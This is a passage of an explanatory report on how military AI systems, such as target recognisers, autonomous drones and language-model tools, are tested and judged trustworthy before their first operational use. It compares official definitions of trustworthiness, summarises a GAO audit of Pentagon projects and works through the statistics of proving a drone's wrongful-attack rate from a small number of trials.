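# Defining and measuring the trustworthiness of military AI systems before their first operational use

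## How military systems are judged before their first use

Armed forces test weapons and other equipment before fielding them, which means issuing them to units for real operations. In this work, usually called test and evaluation, people collect evidence about how a system behaves and then judge that evidence against criteria. The practice is decades old for aircraft, missiles and vehicles, and it works tolerably well for them. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made it harder. Much of the software that now finds targets, steers drones or drafts intelligence summaries learned its behaviour from examples, and armed forces want to field some of it for tasks that no comparable system has carried out in a real operation.

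A military AI system has no operational record before its first use, so officials must decide from other evidence whether it is trustworthy. Trustworthiness is a property of the system itself, and on most accounts it means that the system dependably does what it should and avoids what it should not. Specialists dispute the definition and have not agreed on a level of performance that a military AI system must reach.

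The United States publishes its testing rules in detail, so its procedure is the easiest to follow step by step. A September 2025 executive order gave the US Department of Defense a second name, Department of War, as the trade publication SC World notes. Official documents since then use either name.

### From requirement to fielding

A programme starts from a requirement, a written statement of what the system must do and how well. Until late 2025, the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a group of senior officers, checked the requirements that the services wrote. *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), a Department of War memorandum of 7 November, ordered the council to stop checking them as far as the law allows. Each service is now responsible for its own requirements.

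A programme manager is in charge of the contract, the budget and the schedule. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the instruction that governs the later stages of testing, also requires the manager to set up a team of testers, users, intelligence staff and technical specialists at the start. This team helps draw up the requirements and confirms that they can be measured and tested, then writes the master plan for testing. Confirming this is important for AI. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) begins its list of difficulties with requirements that are too broad, inconsistent, subjective or untestable.

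Developmental testing comes next. Contractors and government engineers test components, then subsystems, then the whole system, and compare the results with the technical specification in the contract. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, describes the purpose as feedback on the design before initial production or deployment. For a drone, this is when engineers find out whether the camera works in rain and what share of test photographs the software labels correctly. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversees developmental testing.

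In operational testing, typical users operate the complete system. Each military department has an operational test agency that reports directly to the head of the service, not to the programme manager. The agency makes the trials as close to combat as it can, with an opposing force, jamming and cyberattacks where the system is likely to face them. The manufacturer's staff may do only the jobs they would also do in a real deployment. The agency's two main judgments concern operational effectiveness and operational suitability. Effectiveness is how well a unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions. Suitability is how well the system can be put into field use and kept there, including its reliability, maintenance, safety and training. Because effectiveness depends on both the soldiers and the machine, a target recogniser with excellent scores can still fail if its operators cannot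 make out what is on the screen. Separate live-fire tests measure how well the system survives attack and how much damage its own weapons do.

Operational trials vary in scale. An early operational assessment may rest on documents and early data alone, while an operational assessment can use a pre-production version of the system. Initial operational test and evaluation is the largest, and requires equipment representative of the production version, trained operators and complete missions. Some programmes on a faster acquisition route hold an operational demonstration instead. Follow-on testing continues after fielding, for instance when engineers modify the system, when its performance degrades, or when it faces a new environment, mission or enemy.

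The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation sits above the service agencies and advises the Secretary of Defense. For systems on an oversight list, the Director approves the test plans in advance and writes a separate report on the results. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) counted 173 such systems in 2025. A major programme may not go beyond low-rate initial production (the small first batch that traditionally supplies the test articles) until the Director has sent that report to the Secretary and to the defence committees of Congress. This rule requires only that the report be delivered, so even a damning report satisfies it.

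An official with milestone decision authority, not the testers or the Director, decides whether to go ahead, weighing the test reports along with cost, schedule and need. Lopez (2026), in *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success*, quotes Secretary Pete Hegseth's November 2025 announcement that authority would run directly from the programme manager to a "portfolio acquisition executive", a new title for the heads of the old programme executive offices. GAO reports that the same reorganisation came with an order to reduce test oversight so that equipment reaches units faster.

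The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Department of the Air Force (DAF), describes what traditionally happens when an Air Force system fails or passes these tests. A system that fails developmental testing goes back to its designers, and one that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing. A system that passes both may go to units. The service declares initial operating capability once an ordinary unit can use the system effectively. Full operational capability, often several years later, marks the end of testing and development.

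### Software that comes out of training

That last milestone depends on the design eventually no longer changing, which seldom happens with learned software. Such software differs from ordinary code in other ways that matter to testers.

In coded software, a programmer writes the rules. If the program must tell a tank from a lorry, the programmer specifies what to measure and where to draw the line. A reviewer can read the rule, dispute it and work out what the program will do with a vehicle that nobody has yet tried. Learned software has no such rule to read. Developers collect labelled examples, perhaps several hundred thousand pictures of vehicles, and an automatic procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers until the program's answers match most of the labels. The difference between the two kinds of software is large, but it is one of degree, since a million lines of hand-written code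 can also behave in ways its programmers did not expect.

Much depends on the training images. The targeting algorithm of the Cheongeom, an anti-tank missile made by the South Korean firm Hanwha Aerospace, was trained on more than 800,000 image frames. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) calculate that this equals between 3.7 and 9.25 hours of footage at ordinary film or video speeds, and they doubt whether that is enough for a weapon. The arithmetic is right, but the comparison is a little unfair, as they partly concede, because the developers probably chose the frames with care, and 800,000 stills from many places, seasons and angles contain far more information than nine hours of film of one road. For a tester, knowing which vehicles, in which conditions, are missing from the set is more useful than knowing its length in hours.

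The National Academies committee treats it as certain that a fielded model will meet conditions absent from its training data and behave in ways nobody anticipated. The committee gives the example of a model that mislabels an object because no such object appeared in training, and notes that the error is much worse when the label feeds a decision about whom to attack. The Department of Defense guidebook describes the result of using such opaque components as "unknown performance in untested scenarios".

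A military AI system's output is often statistical as well. A typical recogniser returns a score, say 0.93 for "tank", and engineers choose the threshold above which the system treats the object as a target. If they raise the threshold, the system mistakes fewer tractors for tanks but misses more real tanks. Its performance is therefore a pair of error rates, both of which depend on the mix of scenes.

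Finally, the software changes as developers retrain models for new conditions. Retraining can alter all of a model's parameters at once, so an update that improves recognition in snow may worsen it in dust. The National Academies committee therefore calls for testing each retrained model under both the old and the new conditions. The pace of updates adds to the difficulty. Programmes on the Pentagon's software pathway must deliver new capabilities at least once a year, whereas the average expected time to a first delivery was about 12 years for the 79 major programmes that GAO examined in 2025. Under the Department of Defense instruction, AI-enabled systems are to have "more dynamic" follow-on testing, and a separate manual covers their operational testing.

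### Four ways to have no record of use

People describe very different systems as never having been put to real use, and the differences between them determine how much evidence evaluators have to start with.

An entirely new design has the least prior evidence to judge it by. Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat is an uncrewed aircraft meant to fly as a wingman to piloted fighters, and Wood and colleagues list it among the aircraft in development for full autonomy across a range of tasks. Its airframe, its software and the way pilots would work with it are all new.

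A new version of a fielded system is a less obvious case of first use, because it keeps the old name. Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to apply machine learning to military imagery, is one of the few examples known to the National Academies committee of AI in a major Air Force programme. The Air Force added Maven software, which had no history of use, to its Distributed Common Ground System, an intelligence-processing network already in the field. It did so outside the normal acquisition process.

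Some systems have already been used in a different setting. Police forces in the United States had used Clearview AI's face-recognition service before the American company offered it to Ukraine during the war with Russia. Wood and colleagues think it was probably used there to identify the dead and possible enemy combatants and to screen people at checkpoints. Error rates from police work would be based on different photographs, taken in different light, and a false match at a wartime checkpoint can have much more serious consequences than an awkward interview.

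The last case is a system whose mission has never occurred. The United States keeps interceptors in Alaska and California to destroy intercontinental ballistic missiles in flight, but no country has ever fired one at the United States. Other parts of the American Missile Defense System have been used in combat, while these interceptors have been on alert since 2004 without being used. The Department of Defense instruction extends operational testing to the Missile Defense System even though it falls outside the standard acquisition process, and testers do stage intercepts. But they have to base these tests on their own assumptions about what an attack would look like, and more years on alert will not show whether those assumptions are right.

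These cases can overlap. An updated drone that moves to another continent, for example, is both a new version and a system in a new setting. American rules already cover most of these cases, because they treat modifications, new environments and new missions as grounds for follow-on testing.

### Four types of military AI

Wood and colleagues argue that people should stop debating "military AI" as though it were one thing, because a criticism of one type of system often doesn't apply to another. Their case is strong for testing, since what counts as a mistake, and who could notice it, varies by type.

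Target recognition takes in an image or another sensor signal and returns a label and a position. It is the easiest type to evaluate, since somebody usually knows what was really in the picture. Related systems that assign risk scores to people are much harder to evaluate, because often nobody knows who really was a fighter. Israel's Lavender system, as described by journalists who interviewed intelligence analysts, calculates each person's score from telephone and messaging data, social-media links and changes of address.

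An autonomous vehicle steers itself, while an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human input at that moment. The amount of autonomy varies widely. The Ukrainian firm TAF Drones sells a module that completes a drone's final approach if jamming cuts the link to the pilot. At the other extreme, the German firm Helsing gave its Centaur software full control of a Gripen E fighter in a trial of air combat against a piloted Gripen, with a human on board to supervise. In air combat, each action changes what happens next, so testers cannot simply run the software on a fixed set of photographs. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) finds that drone autonomy still needs significant pilot involvement, and that most AI in American service is narrow tools that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics.

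Some of the newer tools for that work use language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in reply. These tools draft briefings, condense reports and answer questions in plain English. Palantir, for example, advertises a question-and-answer function for MetaConstellation, its platform for combining satellite, radar and other data. Testers have no single correct summary to score a tool's summary against, and a summary does harm only if a reader believes it. The Department of Defense guidebook does not cover decision aids that do not physically act, so anyone testing one needs other guidance.

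An agent is a language model with access to other software. Given a goal, it makes a plan, calls a tool such as a database or a messaging system, and uses the result to continue. A logistics agent arranging a resupply convoy might query the stocks, choose the route and send out the orders. A tester has to judge the whole sequence of actions, because every step can look sensible and the convoy can still end up in the wrong place.

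### A drone with sixty trials

A hypothetical drone illustrates the difficulty. A crew marks out an area on a map and launches the drone, which identifies and attacks armoured vehicles inside that area without a person confirming each strike. The drone is an autonomous weapon of a new design, with a learned target recogniser. The first software update after fielding would make it a new version, and a move from open steppe to Baltic forest would put it in a new setting.

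The service that wants the drone requires it to make no more than one wrongful attack decision in 1,000. A decision is one occasion on which the drone has detected a possible target and its software must either attack or hold off. It is wrongful if the drone attacks something it should not, such as a tractor, an ambulance, a friendly tank, or a tank whose crew is plainly surrendering. The requirement therefore sets a limit of 0.001 on the drone's failure probability per demand, which is the chance that a system fails on any one occasion when it has to act.

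Under this requirement, holding off from a real enemy tank does not count as wrongful, so a drone that never attacked anything would meet it. The service therefore needs a separate requirement for missed targets. The rate also depends on which occasions testers count. If they scored every bush the camera passed as a correct decision to hold off, the rate would drop even though the drone had not improved.

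The test agency has 60 live trials on a range, each with one decision to score. Live trials use up range time, target vehicles and often the drone. The developers can add any number of simulated runs and results on stored photographs, but people will have watched the complete system attack or hold off only 60 times before an official must decide whether units should have it.

That official first needs to know what it would mean to call the drone trustworthy, since the requirement covers only one of the ways it can go wrong. The official also needs to know why the figure is one in 1,000 rather than one in 100, one in 10,000, or the rate for a tired human gunner. Once the service has settled both points, it still has to ask how much anyone can know about whether this drone meets the standard when it has no record of use.

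## Competing definitions of trustworthiness

An official deciding about the drone has many definitions of trustworthiness to choose from. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a white paper by experts from industry, universities and defence ministries, reports that governments, companies and international bodies have published several hundred AI strategy papers since about 2016. Around 80 of them list the attributes of an ethical AI system, and the lists are similar. The disagreements that matter for a weapon are about whether a trustworthy system must also be lawful, whether its users must handle it properly, and whether anyone must be able to prove that it works.

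### Conditions, expectations and lists

One definition written with military systems in mind comes from Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit body that does research for the Pentagon. Tate counts a system as trustworthy to the extent that it meets three conditions:

- When people employ it correctly, it dependably does well what they intend it to do.
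- When people employ it correctly, it dependably avoids doing undesirable things.
- The people who are supposed to work with it dependably employ it correctly.

The words "to the extent that" make trustworthiness a matter of degree. The definition gives no number for "dependably", so each service has to set its own. For the drone, the service has a figure for wrongful attacks but does not yet have one for doing the intended job well.

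The condition about users is the unusual one. Tate's example is a self-driving car that leaves its driver idle for hours and then needs the driver to act suddenly and decisively. People are bad at this, so the car cannot be trustworthy, however good its software. Tate also cites programs that helped doctors find cancers in medical images during controlled experiments. In clinics, the same kind of program raised costs without improving detection, which researchers have attributed to people behaving differently when they know they are in an experiment. Drone crews on a test range also know they are being tested, so they may behave differently in real operations.

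*A Conceptual Model of Operationalizable Trustworthiness for Autonomous Systems* (Máté, Perez-Palacin and colleagues, 2026) quotes a much shorter definition from ISO/IEC TS 5723, a vocabulary that two international standards bodies published in 2022. It defines trustworthiness as "the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way", but doesn't specify who the stakeholders are. The European Defence Agency paper includes anyone who affects a system or is affected by it. For the drone, that includes the villagers inside the marked area and even the crew of the enemy tank. The crew doesn't want the drone to work, but it can legitimately expect not to be killed after surrendering. Somebody has to choose which expectations count, and the ISO/IEC definition gives no rule for choosing.

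The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), a voluntary guide written mostly for civilian organisations. A trustworthy system is valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias controlled. NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the others, and considers a system only as trustworthy as its weakest characteristic. Some of these characteristics fit weapons badly. For example, NIST defines a safe system as one that does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions, which, read literally, rules out every working weapon.

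The European Defence Agency published a much longer list, of 45 numbered properties, as an annex to its white paper. Each entry has a definition and a space for metrics, or ways to measure the property. Some metrics are precise, such as the one for availability, which is the mean time to failure divided by the sum of that time and the mean time to recovery. A system that runs for 190 hours between failures and takes 10 hours to repair is therefore available 95 per cent of the time. For accountability, the annex only refers readers to related research, and 15 entries list "None" under metrics.

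Missing metrics do little harm for properties such as sovereignty, which testers could not measure on a range anyway, but they are a more serious gap for predictability. The annex defines predictability as whatever "enables reliable assumptions by stakeholders about the output", and a commander needs to make such assumptions when choosing where to launch the drone. Autonomy and certification also lack metrics, as does a separate entry on the autonomy of weapons, which sets out five levels. The drone is at the highest level, where a program selects targets and attacks without further human involvement. Robustness does have metrics, but its definition requires steady performance "under any circumstances", which no drone will achieve.

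Armed forces themselves mostly use principles. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published in October 2026, the Secretary of Defense adopted the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. They require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Responsible means that staff exercise appropriate judgment and care, and equitable means that they try to minimise unintended bias. Traceable means that the relevant people understand the technology and can audit how developers built it. Reliable AI has explicit, well-defined uses and is tested within them, and governable AI can detect unintended consequences and be switched off. The principles therefore describe both the staff and the machine. The reliability principle requires testing but no particular result, so the drone's 60 trials might satisfy it even if the drone did badly.

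NATO's six principles are similar, with the important addition of lawfulness. The other five are responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The British Ministry of Defence prefers the word "dependable". Its 2024 directive, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, puts into practice five earlier principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. British systems must be "demonstrably" reliable, which is more than the American wording requires. But "dependable" also has more than one meaning. The European Defence Agency defines dependability as the ability to perform as and when required, while a widely used computing taxonomy from 2004, as Máté and colleagues summarise it, reserves the word for service that people can justifiably trust.

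### What 128 works have in common

Máté and colleagues reviewed 128 works to find out whether researchers share any view of what makes an autonomous system trustworthy. They found 112 of these by searching databases by hand and following citations. They then used a language model to help screen 343 records from two engineering libraries that matched the search terms for trust and autonomy, and kept 16 more. This was a rapid review, which gives up some of the rigour of a full systematic review to save time, so the team may have missed relevant work. The review also covers autonomous systems in general, without focusing on weapons.

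The review found agreement on broad themes such as dependability, transparency and security, but no mature definition that engineers could apply and measure. The frameworks range from five characteristics to more than 40. Máté and colleagues trace the disagreement to four sources.

Researchers use "autonomous system" to mean anything from a simple automatic controller to a learning agent. Their concerns also depend on their specialism, with experts in physical machines worrying about safety and timing and experts in AI about bias. They emphasise different aspects of autonomy too. For the drone, one researcher might ask who is responsible for a strike, another how much better the drone must be because nobody confirms its targets, and others whether anyone can understand the recogniser or whether testing must start again after each update. Users, engineers and regulators also need different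 things. The stakes vary by field, so an aircraft needs checks that would be wasteful for a less critical machine. A system with learned components also raises questions of bias and accuracy that a rule-based one may not.

Despite these differences, the team sees a common core with two parts, ability and assessability. Ability means that the system dependably does what its makers intend. Assessability is the extent to which stakeholders can examine that behaviour and justify their confidence in it. Drawing mainly on NIST's list, the team divides ability into validity, reliability, safety, security and resilience, and assessability into transparency, explainability, interpretability and accountability. Ability is easier to measure because it has established metrics, such as failure rates and recovery times, while metrics for assessability are less standardised.

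To support the idea of a common core, the team sorted the definitions in 20 works under the two headings. Tate's paper and the ISO/IEC vocabulary fit under both. The sorting is the team's own interpretation, offered for others to inspect "rather than as proof of convergence". Their table also records whether each work presents its ideas as the key to trust, a state of mind, or to trustworthiness, a property of the system. Six do so for trust, seven for trustworthiness and seven for both, so the vocabulary is still fairly muddled after decades of work on the subject.

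The team deliberately leaves privacy and fairness out of the core because they concern what a system should be made to do, whereas ability and assessability concern whether it does what its makers intended and whether people can tell. A customer who cares about fairness can write it into the specification, and testers then check for it like any other requirement. This separation is neat, but it means that a system built for a bad purpose can score well on both parts of the core.

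### Three difficult drones

Three versions of the drone show where the definitions part company.

The accurate but unlawful drone recognises armoured vehicles almost perfectly and easily meets the one-in-1,000 limit on a range with no civilians. But its software does not factor in other people nearby, so it will strike a tank parked against the wall of a full hospital. The proportionality rule in the law of armed conflict prohibits attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

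The sound but misused drone behaves well when crews draw its area correctly. But its map screen is confusing, and crews regularly draw the area so wide that it includes a road full of refugees on tractors.

The good but unprovable drone makes one wrongful decision in 5,000, but nobody can verify this rate because its recogniser is opaque and 60 trials are too few to establish it.

| Definition | Accurate but unlawful | Sound but misused | Good but unprovable |
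|---|---|---|---|
| Tate | Not trustworthy, unless the rules for correct use keep it away from civilians | Not trustworthy | Trustworthy |
| ISO/IEC TS 5723 | Depends on whose expectations count | Depends on whose expectations count | Not trustworthy |
| NIST | Unclear, since lawfulness is not on the list | Probably trustworthy | Weak on transparency and explainability |
| Máté and colleagues | Trustworthy, unless the specification includes the law | Probably trustworthy | Fails on assessability |
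| European Defence Agency catalogue | Could do well, since lawfulness has no entry | Doubtful on governability | Weak on several entries |
| Pentagon principles | Fails, because staff have not taken due care | Fails, for the same reason | Possibly passes |
| NATO principles | Fails on lawfulness | Doubtful on governability | Doubtful on explainability |
| JSP 936 | Fails | Doubtful on understanding | Fails on reliability |

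Several of these verdicts are judgment calls, particularly for the lists, because a list seldom specifies how many of its items a system must satisfy or what to do when two conflict. The European Defence Agency paper makes the same criticism and notes that the usual lists omit proportionality, effectiveness and self-protection, all of which matter to armed forces.

The paper is inconsistent about whether the unlawful drone could be trustworthy. Its chapter on human factors adopts the European Union's civilian guidelines, which define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, so the drone would not qualify. Its chapter on ethics describes trustworthiness as reliability, accuracy, robustness and transparency, and notes that a trustworthy system can still act unethically, giving the example of a highly reliable credit-scoring program that is biased against certain groups. By that description,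 the drone could be trustworthy despite being unlawful.

Tate's definition handles the case better, although it depends heavily on the phrase "employed correctly". If the manual prohibits launching the drone near civilians, correct use never leads to the hospital strike, and the drone may pass. Armed forces treat much of their equipment this way. An artillery shell cannot judge proportionality either, so the people who fire it have to. The official is therefore approving the drone together with the written limits on its use, and changing those limits can change whether the drone is trustworthy.

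The misused drone is a problem for the view that trustworthiness is a property of the machine alone. By Tate's standard, the drone could be trustworthy with one brigade and untrustworthy with another that trained its crews badly, even though the software is identical. The medical programs show why Tate includes users, since testing the software alone would have misled the clinics. His approach also fits operational testing, which already judges equipment in the hands of typical users. An engineer might fairly object that this blames the drone for somebody else's failings. It helps to record why crews make mistakes, because errors caused by a confusing map call for a new screen, while those caused by recklessness need a different remedy.

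The definitions disagree most deeply about the unprovable drone. Under the ISO/IEC definition it is not trustworthy, because nobody can verify that it meets expectations. More testing could make it trustworthy without any change to the drone itself. Tate separates trustworthiness from assurance. A system is trustworthy if it meets his three conditions, and it is *assured* when the responsible authorities have enough justified confidence in it to authorise its use in particular settings. He compares AI with early civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it could bear.

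In practice, the drone that nobody can assess would stay out of service under both definitions, but Tate's separation is more useful to the official deciding what to do next. That drone needs more or better evidence, while one that performs badly needs better engineering. If the only verdict were "not trustworthy", the service would not know which to pay for.

### Reliance without trust

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to call machines trustworthy. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier distinguished trusting people from merely relying on them. Her example is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he had never agreed to keep time for them. Baier held that trust involves depending on someone's goodwill and leaves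 a person open to betrayal.

Mark Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) applies this kind of distinction to AI. Ryan argues that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it, because a machine has no goodwill or other motives and nobody can sensibly hold it responsible for what it does. He adds that calling AI trustworthy risks diverting responsibility from those who develop and use it.

By contrast, Heather Roff and David Danks argue in *"Trust but Verify"* (2018) that soldiers would need to trust a truly autonomous weapon more the way they trust a comrade, by understanding its values, beliefs and dispositions. People can trust ordinary equipment in a thin sense because it is predictable, but Roff and Danks argue that such a weapon will not be predictable enough in the changing conditions of war. They do not rule out the deeper kind of trust in machines, but they think the existing ways of buying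 weapons and training soldiers give it no chance to develop.

Engineers usually reply to Ryan that "trustworthy" is a technical term here. Máté and colleagues leave benevolence and honesty out of their core because a system cannot intend good or be honest as a person can. Tate rejects the popular idea that designers can build trust into a system, since trust depends on the people doing the trusting. The engineers' reply works for testing, because the service could replace "trustworthy" with "fit to rely on" throughout its documents without changing a single trial.

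Changing the wording does not resolve Ryan's concern about responsibility. One answer is that trust in a machine is partly trust in the institutions behind it, a point that Máté and colleagues say definitions rarely address. If the drone attacks an ambulance, the service that told the crew it was safe to use may have betrayed them, even though the drone has not. This answer grants most of what Ryan wants and gives the service a good reason to record who approved the drone and on what evidence.

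Roff and Danks's argument is harder to answer. An official might settle for a low overall error rate, but the crew has to choose where to launch the drone today, so it needs to know when the drone goes wrong. The crew can learn some of this without anything like comradeship. It can learn that the recogniser is poor in snow in the same way that it learns that a vehicle is poor in mud. But an update can make this knowledge out of date overnight, whereas comrades and vehicles seldom change so quickly.

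### Who should write the definition

Engineers, commanders and operators would probably each define trustworthiness differently. Máté and colleagues illustrate this with a robot vacuum cleaner. Its users want clean floors and, if it has a camera, privacy at home. They think little about safety, security or accountability, so the team leaves all three out of the users' definition. Certification agencies want evidence of electrical safety, a security analysis and records of who has accessed the data. Relying on the users' definition does little harm with a vacuum cleaner, but a drone crew's definition might not mention the people on the ground.

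Engineers can turn a definition into something testable. But they may drift towards whatever is easy to measure, and if they work for the manufacturer, they would be setting the standard for their own product. Commanders are responsible for an attack and know the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when their forces may use weapons. But they want the mission to succeed, and may tolerate errors that others would not. Operators know best what the equipment is like to use in the cold and dark, though each crew sees only a small part of what the system does.

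The European Defence Agency paper proposes starting with everyone the system affects. Under its method, value-based engineering, developers first describe in plain language how people will use the system, then work with stakeholders to identify the values at risk and turn these into technical or organisational requirements. A specialist called a value lead runs the process, and an advocate can speak for people unable to take part. The discussion would then at least include the refugees on the road. But the process is slow, and the same paper expects armed forces to retrain some models overnight between missions, so a service could hardly repeat all of it each time.

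Tate doubts that a single notion of trust can serve everybody. The commander and the procurement official need assurance, and the operator needs to rely on the system when, and only when, reliance is warranted. Congress wants the spending justified, and the public wants to believe that the system serves national security within acceptable ethical limits. Tate would replace general talk of trust with a list of specific claims, each with its own audience, evidence and required level of confidence. Structured arguments called assurance cases would connect the evidence to the claims.

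A shared definition would still help contractors, who have to know what to build, and units that receive a drone from another service or an ally, which have to know what the label "trustworthy" covers. The European Defence Agency paper warns that uniform rules are hard to achieve in alliances whose members have different laws and security priorities. Máté and colleagues suggest a compromise in which everyone shares a core definition and adapts the details to each use.

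This is closer to Tate's position than it first seems. His three conditions are a shared definition, and he wants to vary only the evidence and the confidence that each audience requires. For the drone, a common set of questions would probably be enough: what the drone must do, what it must never do, whether ordinary crews will use it properly, and how anyone knows. Each service could fill in its own answers, as long as it did so before the trials, so that it couldn't fit the definition to the results.

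### Ten Pentagon projects

The Pentagon has had common wording for some years, so its experience partly tests what shared wording achieves. In May 2021 the Deputy Secretary of Defense issued six "Responsible AI" tenets for putting the ethical principles into practice. They cover governance, troops' trust, product development and purchasing, requirements validation, cooperation with partners, and the workforce. A 2022 plan divided them into 64 lines of effort.

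For its October 2026 audit, GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army, the Navy and Cyber Command, and asked each about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). For four projects, respondents said that none of the requirements matched the tenets. Three respondents did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and four reported that their offices had not identified any operational risks.

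These figures do not measure how common the problem is across the department, which had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026. GAO warns against generalising from the ten it reviewed. Some of the ten were at an early stage, as GAO's Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, explained in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets.

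A mismatch with the tenets also does not mean that a system is untrustworthy. The tenets mostly concern how the department organises its work, and a project could set a strict and sensible limit on wrongful attacks without consulting them. A project might also repeat the language of the tenets in its requirements and still produce a poor drone.

The survey therefore provides little evidence about the harm caused by lacking a shared standard. GAO did not compare projects with and without one, or count accidents, delays or wasted money. If anything, the four mismatches show that a department can adopt common wording without getting it into the requirements that testers work from. Czyz told NPR that the tenets are in a memo, not a department instruction, which helps explain the mismatches.

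The audit comes closest to showing harm in its account of poor coordination. The council where officials were supposed to work out Responsible AI problems together did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Citing the audit, Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that officials from four components described difficulties in that period that collaboration could have eased. The Air Force, for instance, had trouble learning what other components were doing while it built its own oversight system. Separate offices may well have solved the same problems several times over, although GAO did not estimate the cost. The division in charge of Responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 lines of effort were unfinished that April.

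Some respondents described obstacles that a shared definition would not have removed. A Marine Corps respondent reported that Responsible AI tools were unavailable on classified systems, and an Air Force respondent complained of having too little information about the data and algorithms behind contractors' proprietary models. The official meaning of Responsible AI has also changed since the survey. GAO notes that a new strategy in January 2026 specified that it involves using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. A project that had accepted a supplier's restrictions on use could have matched the department's idea of Responsible AI at the time of the survey but conflicted with it six months later.

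## Reliability and the number of tests it takes to show it

Most definitions of trustworthiness include reliability, which is the part testers can most easily quantify. Reliability is the probability that a system performs its function without failure under stated conditions. The same drone therefore has a different reliability over open steppe in June than over Baltic forest in November.

Engineers express unreliability in two ways. For equipment that acts only when called on, they use the failure probability per demand, as the drone's requirement does. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, give the example of a reactor's emergency shutdown system. For equipment that works continuously, such as the drone's autopilot, engineers use the failure rate, the average number of failures per hour of operation. They can convert one measure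 into the other if they know how often demands arrive. If the drone makes five decisions an hour, a failure probability of 0.001 per decision means one wrongful attack every 200 flying hours on average. The first wrongful attack could come at any decision, and the chance of at least one in 1,000 decisions is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

People often confuse reliability with accuracy, safety and robustness. Accuracy is the share of answers that a program gets right on a set of examples. A recogniser that labels 99 per cent of stored photographs correctly is accurate, but the drone carrying it is unreliable if its computer overheats and restarts on every fifth flight. Safety concerns whether a system causes harm. A drone that loses power and comes down in an empty field has failed without hurting anyone. Robustness is how well a system keeps performing outside its specified conditions.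 A drone specified only for clear weather may never fail in it and still be useless in fog.

Under the drone's requirement, only a wrongful attack counts as a failure.

### What a clean run of trials shows

Suppose the drone completes its trials without a wrongful attack. Let p be its true but unknown probability of failure per demand. Its chance of completing one trial without failure is 1 − p, and its chance of completing n independent trials without failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can then rule out values of p that would have made this result very unlikely, usually those for which (1 − p)ⁿ is below 0.05. The largest remaining value is the upper bound on p at 95 per cent confidence.

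Solving for the number of trials gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3, and for small p the denominator is close to −p, so n is about 3/p. For the drone's limit of 0.001, the exact formula gives 2,995 clean trials, roughly 50 times as many as the test agency has. For 99 per cent confidence, n is about 4.6/p, and the drone would need 4,603 clean trials.

If all 60 available trials are clean, the same formula gives an upper bound on p of 1 minus the 60th root of 0.05, or about 0.049. A perfect result on the range would therefore show only that the drone makes fewer than about 49 wrongful decisions in 1,000, when the service wants no more than one. The trials also do little to distinguish good drones from bad ones. A drone that exactly met the requirement would have a 94 per cent chance of a clean run, but one with ten times that error rate would still have a 55 per cent chance.

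At 95 per cent confidence, a drone whose failure probability was at or above the bound would pass the test no more than one time in 20. The probability that this particular drone meets its limit also depends on what people had reason to believe before the trials. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) nevertheless describes 95 per cent confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the claim is true, and many engineers read it that way.

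One wrongful attack in 60 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 4.9 to about 7.7 per cent. To show a rate of at most 1 in 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence, a test that allows one failure needs about 4,740 trials, and a test that allows two needs about 6,300. The agency has to choose the plan in advance. If it aims for 2,995 clean trials, sees one failure and only then extends the test to 4,740, a drone with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has about a 7.6 per cent chance of passing under one plan or the other, instead of the intended 5 per cent.

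Buying fewer drones would not reduce the number of trials needed. Sandia National Laboratories (2010) explains that testers drawing weapons from a nuclear stockpile use a different formula, because they do not put a tested weapon back before choosing the next. When the stockpile is small, they need fewer tests because the tested weapons make up a large share of it. But every drone carries the same software, so the trials sample the situations that the software might meet, and there is no limit to those situations however few drones are bought.

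### Failure rates that nobody can test for

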